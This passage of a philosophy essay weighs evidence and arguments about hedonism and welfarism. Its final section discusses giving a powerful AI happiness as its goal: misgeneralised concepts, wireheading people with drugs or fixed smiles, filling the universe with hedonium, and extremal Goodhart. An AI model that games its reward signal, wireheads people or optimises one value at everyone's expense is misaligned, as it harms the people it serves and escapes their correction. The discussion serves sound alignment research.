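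Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They scored 0.09 standard deviations better than those who stayed on an index based on questions about happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety, depression and similar topics. That is about enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to 54th from the bottom. After the month ended, they used Facebook less than the others did and asked for less money to stay off it again.

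So people had wanted about $100 to give up something that, on average, was making them slightly less happy. The effect was small, though, and everyone knew whether they had left Facebook, so some may have reported feeling better because they thought they ought to. The experiment also excluded the people who wanted the most money to leave, and they may have enjoyed Facebook the most. And when Allcott and colleagues sent people text messages asking how they felt at that moment, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. This is a serious gap for a hedonist, because she cares about how people feel from moment to moment.

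A 2025 study by Allcott and a larger team covered about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. Some stayed away for six weeks, and a comparison group stayed away for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. With so many participants, these effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are even smaller than the effect in the earlier study.

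Each of these people left while their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked what students would want if everyone left together. In a 2023 version of the paper, students needed to be paid an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to give up Instagram, if the other students at their university stayed on. But they would pay an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. Many seem to have used these platforms mainly because being the only one missing would be worse than staying.

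Students who had never seen a university without TikTok had to guess what it would be like, and given the research on forecasting, we shouldn't rely too much on the exact amounts. Even so, the finding shows a problem with inferring what people want from what they do. A student's daily scrolling shows that she prefers using TikTok to being left out, but not that she would rather TikTok didn't exist.

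### Happiness as the measure

It is tempting to argue from these experiments to hedonism:

1. People often get what they want and are no happier for it.
2. If something makes a person no happier, it does her no good.
3. So getting what one wants often does one no good.

The second step is most of what hedonism claims, so the argument can't support hedonism. Most of these studies measure the results of people's choices by how they feel, which assumes that feelings are what matter. A different measure could lead to the opposite conclusion. The people Allcott and colleagues paid to leave Facebook knew less about the news at the end of the month than those who stayed. If knowledge is good for people in itself, they lost something by leaving, and a researcher who cared only about knowledge could have reported that Facebook was good for its users.

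Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, consider judging economic policies by people's experiences instead of their preferences, partly because people forecast those experiences badly. These errors are a good reason to distrust preferences based on expected enjoyment. But a dialysis patient may want a kidney so that he can travel, or so that his wife no longer has to drive him to hospital. That desire was not a mistake just because his mood afterwards improves less than he expected.

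The experiments are still a problem for a simple desire theory, most clearly when people's own desires conflict with the choice they made. A month without Facebook reduced how much money people wanted in exchange for giving it up again, and many addicts desperately want to be rid of their cravings. A desire theorist can agree that something has gone wrong in such cases without appealing to pleasure or pain. She can appeal to the desires people would have if they knew more, or to their desires about their lives as a whole. An objective list theorist who includes pleasure on the list can also accept all the results.

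### Trying to be happy

People who value happiness highly may be less happy than those who value it less. In 2011 the psychologist Iris Mauss and colleagues found that among women whose lives were going fairly smoothly, those who agreed more strongly with statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me" reported lower well-being and more symptoms of depression. The researchers found no such pattern among women under a lot of stress.

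Unhappy people might think about happiness more, so Mauss and colleagues also ran an experiment with about 70 women. Some read a fake newspaper article about the importance of happiness, and the others read a similar article about making accurate judgements. They then watched either a cheerful film clip or a sad one. Those who had read about happiness enjoyed the cheerful clip less than the others did, apparently because they were disappointed by how they felt. The articles made no difference to how people felt after the sad clip, which nobody would expect to make them happy.

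Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein had reported a similar result in 2003. People who tried to feel as happy as possible while listening to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* ended up in a worse mood than people who just listened. But that piece is violent and ends with a human sacrifice. When Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon ran a similar experiment in 2013 with a cheerful piece by Aaron Copland, people who tried to feel happier succeeded. Trying to feel happy may backfire mainly when there is little to be happy about, though this doesn't explain the result with Mauss's cheerful film.

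The link between valuing happiness and being unhappy also varies from place to place. Brett Ford and colleagues reported in 2015 that being more motivated to pursue happiness was associated with lower well-being in the United States, higher well-being in Russia and East Asia, and neither in Germany. They suggested that people in Russia and East Asia are more likely to look for happiness in the company of others. These were correlations, and the study didn't test whether more social Americans would benefit from pursuing happiness.

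Mauss has since revised the original idea. In 2024, she, Felicia Zerwas and colleagues distinguished aspiring to happiness, or thinking it very important, from worrying about it, which includes repeatedly judging whether one is happy enough. The first questionnaire had combined the two. Across several samples totaling 1,815 people, aspiring to happiness wasn't associated with lower well-being, but worrying about it was. People who worried tended to feel bad about their feelings even during pleasant events. A woman who badly wants to enjoy a party may well do so if she doesn't spend the evening checking whether she is enjoying it. These results fit Butler's modest claim about attention better than his stronger claim that a person who cares only about her own happiness will have none.

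## Whether anything besides well-being matters

The evidence so far concerns what is good for a person. Even if all of it had favoured hedonism, it would not show that happiness is the only thing of ultimate value. That conclusion also requires welfarism, the view that nothing ultimately matters except how well individuals' lives go. Questionnaires and experiments do little to test this view, and the arguments about it rely on imagined worlds even more than the arguments about well-being did.

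### The parts of utilitarianism

Utilitarians are the best-known welfarists. Their theory combines several claims:

1. The right act is the one with the best outcome.
2. How good an outcome is depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it.
3. To compare outcomes, we add up everyone's well-being, and equal benefits count equally no matter who gets them.

The second claim is welfarism. None of the three claims includes an account of what well-being is, so a utilitarian can be a hedonist, a desire theorist or an objective list theorist. The claims imply that happiness is the sole ultimate value only if we add hedonism about well-being. That conclusion doesn't require the first claim, since someone could believe that only happiness is good in itself and still think it wrong to kill one person to make others happier.

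Suppose that three sisters have grown up believing that their father drowned while saving a child. In fact he walked out on them, and their aunt made up the story. Nobody else knows, and she can either tell them or take the secret to her grave. If anyone asked the sisters, all three would say that they would rather know such a thing than believe a comforting lie. The rest of their lives would contain the following amounts of pleasure:

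- The aunt keeps the secret: 8 + 8 + 8 = 24
- The aunt tells the truth: 6 + 7 + 7 = 20

A hedonistic utilitarian will want the aunt to keep quiet. An objective list theorist may think that each sister gains *w* units from knowing the truth about her own life, on top of any pleasure. If the aunt tells them, the total is then 20 + 3*w*, which is more than 24 if *w* is greater than 4/3.

If *w* is 1.5, the truth gives a total of 24.5. The eldest sister has 7.5 and would have been better off with the lie, but her sisters have 8.5 each, and their gains outweigh her loss. If *w* is 1.2, two of the three sisters are still better off with the truth, but the total is only 23.6, so the aunt should say nothing. These conclusions depend on the third claim as well as on the list.

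A desire theorist's ranking depends on which desires she counts. If each sister wants the truth more than she wants the extra pleasure, then telling them is better for each of them, so the theorist doesn't need to add anything up. But they have never suspected the story, so perhaps they would want the truth if they did, but don't want it now. A theorist who counts informed desires can include this preference. One who counts only actual desires has to appeal to a different one, such as a general wish that their family not lie to them. And if Heathwood is right that only genuine attraction matters, the lie may be better for them, because they could choose the truth without finding it attractive.

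These theorists all look only at what the sisters themselves gain or lose. Moore instead compared the value of whole universes in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He imagined one person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of it real. He thought a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one where the scenery and company existed, partly just because the person's beliefs would be false. Since Moore rejected the notion of "good for", he didn't mean the person was worse off. Someone who followed him could add 3*w* to the value of the outcome without adding anything to the sisters' well-being, and the totals would be the same. So a preference for the truth here, like the feeling that something is wrong in the life of Kagan's deceived businessman, may count against hedonism about well-being or against welfarism, and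 it isn't always clear which.

### What could be good if it is good for no one?

Defenders of welfarism often begin by asking why a bridge, a law or a vaccine is valuable. To explain its value, we eventually point to someone whose life it improves. It can seem mysterious how anything could matter if it made no difference to anyone.

Sidgwick made a similar appeal in a passage that Moore quotes. He noticed that an artist may devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking of the people who will see them, and that someone may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who in particular has it. But he expected that anyone who considered the alternatives clearly would agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only if they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human existence. This view falls short of hedonism because it leaves excellence as a possible ultimate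 good. It isn't quite welfarism either, since excellence may not benefit the person who has it.

Welfarists cannot use the hedonist's best argument about well-being. That argument relies on Railton's idea that a person's good must not be alien to her, which makes it hard to believe that knowledge benefits someone who neither wants nor enjoys it. Heathwood points out that there is no similar argument about the value of the world, because nothing could attract or excite the universe. The fact that a just distribution of happiness doesn't appeal to the universe is therefore no reason to doubt that the distribution is good.

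Stating welfarism also raises a puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a world that contains only a Vermeer painting with a world that contains only one person, whose life is good for them. We want to say that the second world is better than an empty one. But if the *world* is good, then something seems to be good besides what is good for the person. One solution is to stop calling worlds good and say only that the life is good for the person and that this may give us a reason to bring it about. A utilitarian who adopts this solution has to restate her theory, because it relies on ranking outcomes as better or worse.

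The question "What could be good if it is good for no one?" is therefore a weak argument by itself, because welfarism's critics think they can answer it.

### Beauty that nobody sees

Moore thought that beauty matters even if it adds nothing to anyone's well-being. Sidgwick had claimed that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore replied that he would, and asked his readers to imagine two worlds. One contains everything they most admire on earth, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth. No human being will ever live in or see either one. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world exist, and that if we could do nothing more useful, it would be our duty to produce it. He admitted that nobody is likely to face such a choice, and that in any real choice the effects on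 conscious beings would matter more.

The case needs some changes before it can test welfarism. Moore excluded human beings, but a welfarist who cares about animals would still need to know whether any live in the filth. He also put trees in the beautiful world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a plant's life might be good for the plant, and if so, a welfarist could prefer the beautiful world for the trees' sake. The beautiful world should therefore contain only rock, water and light, and the ugly world only lifeless sludge.

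Welfarists can then reply that we can't imagine the two worlds without picturing them. The first looks pleasant and the second disgusting, and it is hard to be sure that these reactions don't affect our judgment. The freebie problem applies here too, since choosing the beautiful world requires no sacrifice. Asking what people would give up for it would be more revealing. Suppose we could turn the sludge into mountains by giving one person a headache for an hour. If unseen beauty has a value worth mentioning, a whole planet of it should be worth a headache, but many people would probably refuse.

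In *The Ideal*, Moore agreed with Sidgwick that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he implicitly denied in a 1912 book that beauty has any value on its own. Even a negligible value would make welfarism false, but Moore's judgement that unseen beauty has value is weak evidence against welfarism, because he gave it up within ten years.

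Moore had a second reply to Sidgwick, which doesn't require unseen beauty to be good at all. Sidgwick had argued that a world without any pleasure would have no value, and that pleasure must therefore be the only ultimate good. Moore objected that pleasure could be necessary for anything to have value without being the only thing that adds value. He thought that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values its parts would have alone, and called this the principle of organic unities. In the encyclopedia's notation, the value of a whole is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* and *b* are the values of the parts and *c* is the extra value of having them together. For example:

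- Admiring a beautiful landscape, whether or not it exists: *a* = 3
- The landscape's existing, whether or not anyone sees it: *b* = 0
- Admiring a landscape that really exists: 3 + 0 + 4 = 7

The landscape adds 4 units here, although it is worth nothing on its own. This blocks Sidgwick's argument for hedonism. It threatens welfarism less, because a welfarist can say that the extra 4 units are good for the person who sees the landscape.

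### Virtue and desert

In the 1930 book that describes his just and unjust universes, Ross also imagined two universes with equal amounts of pleasure. Everyone in one universe is thoroughly virtuous, while everyone in the other is vicious. He thought the first was obviously better. A hedonist might object that the comparison is impossible, because virtuous people make one another happier. Ross answered that the amounts of pleasure could still be equal if the virtuous people suffered from much more disease.

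It is hard to imagine a universe full of cruel and dishonest people without expecting them to hurt each other, and this may influence our judgement even though Ross stipulates that the totals are equal. But if Ross is right, his universes are a counterexample to hedonism about value, though not necessarily to welfarism, since an objective list theorist may believe that virtue is good for the virtuous. Hooker can't give that reply, because he doubts that moral goodness is part of well-being.

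Ross went further and held that even the smallest amount of virtue is worth more than any amount of pleasure or relief from pain. If so, one person's slightly more generous intention could outweigh the suffering caused by a plague. One can reject this and still think that virtue has some value of its own.

Desert is more difficult for welfarists. If it is better for the virtuous to be happy and the vicious miserable than the other way round, they can't explain this by adding justice to the list of things that benefit people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross later described justice as a good that consists in relations between individuals and isn't "resident in" any of them. People who believe in deserved punishment think it can be right to harm someone even if nobody benefits, which welfarists have to deny.

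Moore treated desert as another organic unity. Suppose that a man's vice has a value of −10 and his suffering a value of −4, and that the combination of the two adds 6 because he deserves to suffer. If he goes unpunished, the total is −10. If he suffers, it is −10 − 4 + 6 = −8, which is still bad but a little better. On this view, his pain is bad even though he deserves it. According to the encyclopedia's entry on Moore, this makes sense of how we ought to feel about punishment, which is partly satisfied that justice is being done and partly sorry about the pain. If deserved pain were simply good, we ought to be delighted by it.

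Welfarists reply that punishment is usually useful because it deters people and reassures victims, so societies have good reason to teach their members to want it. We can try to remove these benefits by imagining that the last person alive is an unrepentant murderer. If he gets a toothache, nobody will learn a lesson from it or feel that justice has been done. Some people will still think that the toothache makes the world better, but this is easy to doubt.

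The appeal to desert is more persuasive when it concerns who gets something good. Suppose that either the murderer or the nurse who cared for his victims can have one pleasant afternoon, and that each would enjoy it equally. Almost everyone would choose the nurse. A welfarist has to say that the two outcomes are equally good, and that our preference for the nurse comes from a habit that is useful in other cases but not in this one.

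Pleasure in cruelty raises the same issue. Heathwood suggests that Ted Bundy, a serial killer who enjoyed hurting his victims, offends us partly because he benefited from what he did. If so, the case counts against welfarism, because the benefit seems to make the world no better. A hedonist about value can still say that the pleasure, considered by itself, was a good thing that came with an enormous evil.

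### Equality

Suppose Ines's cassava grows well in one valley but not in the next, where the soil is too salty. The farmers in the first valley have lives worth 9, and those in the second have lives worth 5. Then a fire destroys the new plants, and everyone has a life worth 5. People who think inequality is bad in itself have to say that the fire made things better in one way, even though it helped nobody and hurt half the farmers. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

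An egalitarian can accept that the fire was a disaster overall and still hold that it made things better in one way. The objection is decisive only if an outcome can't be better in any way unless it is better for someone. But that principle is very close to welfarism, and it also rules out the value of desert and of unseen beauty, so someone who agrees with Ross about the just universe can't consistently use it against equality. Still, many people find it absurd to praise the fire in any way, and their reaction is some evidence for the principle.

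Welfarists also have ways to care about inequality without valuing equality itself. A sack of cassava does more good for a hungry family than for a well-fed one, so adding up well-being will often favour sharing. If that isn't enough, they can give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. For example, we might take the square root of each person's well-being before adding:

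| Two people's well-being | Ordinary total | Total of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 0 | 16 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 9 and 4 | 13 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

A utilitarian prefers the first outcome, and a prioritarian prefers the second. Neither sees anything good in the fire, since it lowers some people's well-being and raises nobody's.

Whether egalitarians count as welfarists depends on the definition. *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, a chapter on how utilitarians should understand the good of persons, distinguishes a weak form of welfarism from a stronger one. The weak form is only the claim that we can rank outcomes if we know how well off everyone is. Egalitarians can accept this, because that information is enough to work out how equal people are, but people who believe in desert can't, because they also need to know who has behaved well. If welfarism means that nothing except individuals' well-being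 has ultimate value, however, then anyone who values equality for its own sake rejects it.

### Whether people are containers for happiness

Some critics object that utilitarians value well-being in the wrong way. Singer once said that one version of the theory treats sentient beings as receptacles of something valuable, so that it doesn't matter if one breaks, as long as its contents can go into another without spilling. Rawls similarly complained that utilitarians don't take the distinction between persons seriously.

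In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell defends utilitarianism by separating two versions of this objection. The first is about why happiness matters. Suppose Bob is in agony. One kind of utilitarian wants to relieve his pain because it adds to the total pain in the universe. Chappell calls her view utility fundamentalism. Another wants to relieve it because it is bad for Bob. To show the difference, Chappell imagines that both become convinced that some pain of Bob's is good for him in itself. The second utilitarian would no longer see any reason to remove it, apart from its effects. The first would still want it gone, because she never cared whether pain was good or bad for anyone. Chappell agrees with the critics that the first view is perverse, but he sees no reason for utilitarians to hold it.

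The second version is about whether one person can replace another. Connie has enough antidote for one of two people who have been poisoned. The total well-being will be the same whichever she saves, so she is indifferent, as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she is making a serious moral mistake, but not one that utilitarianism requires. She has a single desire for as much well-being as possible, when she should have a separate desire for the good of each person. She would then be torn between the two victims and, having saved one, would regret the other's death for that person's own sake.

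The philosopher Seth Lazar questions whether Connie's view is possible. *Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) quotes his objection that total well-being simply *is* the well-being of all the individuals taken together, so nobody could value the total for its own sake and each person's share only as a means. But people do seem to value some things in this way. Chappell's example is a foot massage. He doesn't care which foot is massaged, provided that the pleasure is the same, and if he gets one massage he doesn't mourn the other. He wants pleasant sensations, and each foot is just a place to have them. Connie thinks about total well-being and individual people in the same way.

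Chappell's reply changes what a utilitarian should feel much more than what she should do. If the aunt tells the three sisters the truth and *w* is 1.5, the eldest loses half a unit. On Chappell's view, her sisters' gains outweigh this loss but don't cancel it. The aunt should still tell them, just as she should if she cared only about the total.

If someone with 40 units of happiness ahead of her died suddenly and a stranger with 41 came into existence in her place, most people wouldn't think the world had improved. Chappell suggests that death is bad partly because it thwarts a person's plans, which could easily outweigh the extra unit. A hedonist can't count this harm, because the dead woman never experiences the failure of her plans. He can value her separately from the stranger and regret her death, but he has to conclude that the world is better by one unit.

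The disagreement matters most when we consider people who don't exist yet. If happiness is good only because it is good for someone who matters, it isn't obvious why we should create new happy people, since nobody misses out if we don't. Chappell accepts that we can't want a merely possible child to exist for the child's own sake. He suggests that we can want it for the sake of the world, and still distinguish between Bill's having a happy child and Max's having one. But wanting happiness for the sake of the world sounds rather like what he criticised in utility fundamentalism. Utility fundamentalists don't have this difficulty, because they think more happiness is better whoever has it. On their view, it might be better still to replace everyone with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasant experience as possible and nothing else.

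Someone who thinks happiness matters because people matter can still be a hedonist about well-being and a welfarist. She can hold that making individuals happier is the only way to make the world better. But she would find it misleading to say that happiness is the only thing that ultimately matters, because she cares about happiness for the sake of the people who have it.

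## Happiness as the goal of a powerful AI

Nobody can make hedonium yet, so wishing to replace everyone with it does no harm. But a powerful enough AI might be able to make it, and people who worry about such systems have argued for about twenty-five years over whether happiness would be a good goal to give them.

They disagree about whether happiness is the right goal and about whether anyone could give an AI this goal. A system trained to make people happy might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied happiness during its training. A convinced hedonist can therefore believe that happiness is the right goal and still be very pessimistic about giving it to an AI.

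### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that machines much more intelligent than people should love everyone unconditionally. He didn't trust rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Rules are always ambiguous, and he imagined a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed to shape what the machines want instead:

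1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Build the result permanently into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforces whatever behaviour led to it and unhappiness discourages it.

The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and would value health and wealth as well.

Hibbard warned against reducing all this to a single number. If three people's happiness is 8, 6 and 1 out of 10, the average is 5, and killing the third person raises it to 7. He wanted the machine to be more like a mother who values each of her children and helps most where she is most needed. Five years later, in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard (2006) suggested giving everyone who dies the lowest possible score. If that score is 0, killing the third person lowers the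 average to 14 ÷ 3 = 4.7, so the machine has no reason to do it. He also hoped averaging would remove any reason to increase the population. It does remove the reason to create people who are no happier than average, but adding a fourth person at 10 would still raise the average from 5 to 6.25. So even someone who is sure only happiness matters has to decide how to combine different people's happiness before giving a machine the goal.

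### Whether a machine would learn the right concept

In *Magical Categories*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He illustrates the problem with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. It classified new photographs from the same collection perfectly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

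Examples alone don't determine which concept a machine learns. There are 2⁴ = 16 black-and-white images that are two pixels wide and two pixels high, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the images, 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting the other six still fit those labels. With images 256 pixels square, the number of possibilities is vastly larger. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises. Hibbard's training examples would not include microscopic smiley faces, so nobody would have told the machine that these don't count.

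Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky answers that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as the trainer would. The machine could see the difference and still count both as smiles. Yudkowsky (2006), in an email to Hibbard, also part of the *Re: Two draft papers* exchange, adds that an AI doesn't read through its code and hand it back if the programmers made a mistake, because the AI *is* the code. While the AI is weak, it can't make smiley faces in large numbers, so nobody can correct it for doing so. By the time it can, its trainers' frowns count for very little against all those faces.

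By then Hibbard had given up on building in a fixed way of recognising happiness. He wanted the machine to keep learning from people what happiness is, and argued that if it were rewarded for agreeing with them, it would classify things much as they do, because people also learn concepts from limited examples and still agree that a smiley face isn't a human being. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would remain, since the machine might then mass-produce things that resembled people agreeing with it.

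Hibbard was right that recognition would improve. Current AI systems can tell a smiling person from a drawing of a smile and explain why the drawing isn't happy. Yudkowsky's counting argument shows that good results in training don't guarantee good results later, but it doesn't show that smiley faces are a likely result, because a machine may be much more likely to learn the concepts people use. Even then, a machine can correctly identify what people mean by happiness without having the goal of making them happy, just as a con artist may know exactly what would make his victim happy without wanting to bring it about.

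### Wireheading

A machine with a perfect concept of a smile might still not make anyone happy. Yudkowsky suggests that it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. This is a case of wireheading, named after the idea of stimulating the brain's reward system through a wire. A wireheading machine acts directly on a signal of happiness, or on the brain, instead of improving people's lives in ways that would normally make them happy.

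Both kinds of wireheading appear in an earlier exchange. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes Yudkowsky's objection that a machine with Hibbard's goal could satisfy it with a euphoria drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. A hedonist should count the mannequins as a failure because they feel nothing, but should count the drug as a success if it keeps people extremely happy for the rest of their lives. Someone who finds the drug almost as bad as the mannequins is objecting to the goal itself, so making the machine better at recognising happiness won't satisfy her.

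Berridge's work on wanting and liking suggests that a machine that measured happiness by how eagerly people came back for more could also go wrong, by producing cravings without pleasure. A hedonist would count this as a failure, but it would be hard to notice because people would keep asking for more. Companies already train AI assistants using people's approval, which is an imperfect signal for similar reasons.

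New technology also creates cases that earlier examples don't cover. Yudkowsky points out that a machine trained on examples of living and dead people in ancient Greece would have learned nothing about whether to turn off a severely brain-damaged patient's life support, which didn't exist then. Examples of people enjoying dinners and weddings likewise don't settle whether permanent chemical bliss is what we meant by happiness. We have to decide what the right goal is before we can say whether the machine has learned it.

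### The argument that people already want hedonium

Nearly everyone thinks that happiness is good and misery bad, and people have often done harm by putting something else first. Yudkowsky, who doesn't think happiness is all that matters, gives the example of laws against oral sex. The legislators would have done better to think only about what people enjoyed. This is a good reason to include happiness among an AI's goals, but a much weaker reason to make it the only one.

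The boldest argument for making it the only one is that people already want hedonium without realising it. Its starting point is *valence*, which measures how strongly someone would prefer to live one moment again rather than another. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People sometimes reject what they most want, because they judge by something that usually goes along with it.
2. People who reject hedonium make this mistake. They judge by humanity and variety, which usually go along with valence.
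3. A complete description of everyone's experiences is a complete description of a situation.
4. So how good a situation is depends only on the experiences in it, and is proportional to their total valence.
5. So people who thought clearly would want an AI to fill the universe with as much valence as possible.

Jack's choice between two piles of banknotes illustrates the first step. Seeing them from a distance, he picks the larger one. When he gets closer and finds that it contains one-dollar bills and the smaller pile contains hundreds, he changes his mind immediately, because all he wanted was money. If the argument is right, people who got a closer look at hedonium would change their minds in the same way. But nearly all of Rowland's respondents chose reality for Boris, even though he would be equally happy in the machine. Perhaps they too were confusing reality with something that usually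 accompanies it, but a defender of hedonium has to show this.

The argument that humanity doesn't matter uses the example of descendants who, a million years from now, are cleverer and happier than we are but no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. Most people would still care how these descendants' lives went, so belonging to our species can't be essential. That seems right, but they would presumably have friends, plans and some understanding of the world. Hedonium needn't include any of these, so someone can object to it without being prejudiced in favour of her own species.

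The case against variety compares ten seconds on a beach with five seconds on a beach and five by a waterfall, with every second equally pleasant. If we still prefer the second option, we may be imagining extra pleasure from the change of scene, though the comparison already includes any such pleasure. This is a fair warning about how people judge imagined cases. But the argument then extends to the claim that a lifetime of staring at a wall in perfect bliss is better than an ordinary, fairly happy life. Someone could easily be indifferent between the two ten-second options and still reject this claim. Kraut, for instance, would say that the person staring at the wall has too narrow a range of experiences, however pleasant they are.

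The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third, because experiences could form what Moore called organic unities. If two experiences have valences *x* and *y*, a complete list includes both numbers, but the value of the whole could still be *x* + *y* + *xy*. Kagan's deceived businessman is a possible example. A list of everyone's experiences includes the deception, since it includes what his family secretly think of him. But the mismatch between their thoughts and his seems to be what is bad, and adding up valences leaves that out. Even if the values of experiences did add up, the value of each might depend on something besides its valence.

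The definition of valence is also a problem for the argument. A woman might want to relive the day her daughter was born because her daughter really was born that day. If such reasons count toward valence, it doesn't measure only how a moment feels, and hedonium may have less of it than its defenders think. If they don't count, the argument assumes from the start that only feelings matter.

Finally, people often imagine hedonium as computers running the most efficient possible simulation of bliss. If computers can't have pleasant experiences, an AI that filled the galaxies with them would produce nothing of value to a hedonist. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing AI systems may already have well-being. But they think a system can have well-being without being conscious, so their conclusion wouldn't reassure a hedonist who cares only about how things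 feel.

### Whether human preferences would waste the future

A hedonist can also accept that people don't want hedonium but deny that this settles whether an AI should create it. People value family, friends and status partly because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If we could live through every experience in every possible universe and then rank the universes, we might put one that contained nothing but ecstasy at the top. If so, an AI that respected people's current preferences might forgo most of the value it could produce. A few centuries ago, people might have used such an AI to impose their religion forever, and our own preferences may be just as limited.

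Although this argument is impartial between people, it isn't impartial between theories of value, because it asks us to rank universes by living through the experiences in them. That leaves out anything that makes no difference to how those experiences feel. As Kahane argued, the appeal to evolution also casts at least as much doubt on the value of pleasure as on the value of other things. If we should worry about making a mistaken religion permanent, we should also worry about making a mistaken hedonism permanent.

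Still, ordinary preferences might waste most of the future's value even if hedonism is false. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought ask how hard it would be to reach a very good future, assuming that humanity survives. They measure futures against the best feasible one, which they define as better than 99.99% of the ways they think things could go. A "mostly-great" future has at least half of that future's value, and a "near-best" future, or eutopia, has at least 90%.

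As a test case, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Nature is thriving, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. Many people would be delighted by this future, but they argue that it could still fall far short of how good the future could be. It might be tiny compared with a civilisation that spread across the galaxy, or people might own artificial beings who deserved rights.

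They suggest that the value of a future may be the *product* of several factors. Suppose there are seven, such as freedom, happiness and the treatment of artificial beings, and a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on each. If value is the average of the scores, this future has 90% of the possible value. If value is their product, it has about 48% (0.9⁷), and a future that scores 0 on any factor is worth nothing.

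MacAskill and Moorhouse define these percentages in terms of gambles. They count eutopia as more than twice as good as another future if an even chance of eutopia or extinction would be better than getting that other future for certain. So if the common-sense utopia has less than half of eutopia's value, we should hope for the gamble. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. They also say that it could be wrong to *choose* such a gamble even if it would be better, and that some reasonable moral views don't allow such comparisons at all.

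A hedonist who adds up everyone's happiness may think the common-sense utopia is almost worthless compared with a galaxy of hedonium, while a pluralist may think the reverse. A narrow target therefore makes it more important to aim at the right thing, but doesn't show that the right thing is happiness. Hedonists could also disagree with each other. Suppose hedonium consists of a million very short lives, each containing 1 unit of happiness. If we simply add these up, they are worth 1,000,000. On a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed level from each life's happiness before adding, they are worth −4,000,000 if that level is 5.

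### The pill and the fragility of value

The futurist Greg Stock once predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take one. He also wouldn't enter a simulated world, even if another pill could make him forget doing so.

Yudkowsky doesn't think discoveries matter apart from people. He says he wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody saw them. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. He adds that the joy needn't be anyone's only reason for seeking the discovery. Similarly, if he takes ibuprofen while writing an essay, he wants to get rid of his headache, but he may also want to finish the essay.

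Like a refusal of the experience machine, his answer may reflect what he thinks is worthwhile rather than what he thinks is good for him. But this distinction matters less when we choose a goal for an AI, because we are deciding what the future should be like, not just what would benefit each person in it. Someone who would rather live in a world where people make real discoveries has a reason not to give an AI a goal that ignores such discoveries. A hedonist about value has to say that she is mistaken, or that her preference should count only because satisfying it would please her.

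Yudkowsky has also made the much stronger claim that losing a single dimension of human value could make the future worthless. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's examples. If people lost their capacity for boredom, they might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. Without concern for contact with reality, they might all end up in experience machines. And without consciousness, nobody would exist to enjoy anything.

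The main argument for this claim is that happiness may stop going together with other goods when a powerful system pushes it to its limit. Among ordinary lives, the happiest ones usually include friends and interesting work, so choosing the happiest would also give a pluralist much of what she wants. But a powerful AI could choose from every possible arrangement of matter, and we have no particular reason to expect the one with the most happiness to include friends or interesting work. AI researchers call this problem extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people rely on it for control.

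Carlsmith thinks the argument needs a fuller account of when and why the two goals diverge. He notes that some people, including some of his friends, are content with the idea of endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin everything, most people would ruin the future by one another's standards. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure might each think the other's hedonium was worthless. Perhaps everyone would agree after enough reflection, but nobody has shown this.

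Someone who took the argument to its conclusion would trust nobody but herself with the future, and perhaps not even herself if reading another book changed her values. Carlsmith suggests much of the problem comes from imagining that one agent gets complete control and pursues its goal as far as possible. People with different values manage to live together partly because none of them has that much power. But he doesn't think dividing power among several AIs would be enough, because all of them might be indifferent to human beings.

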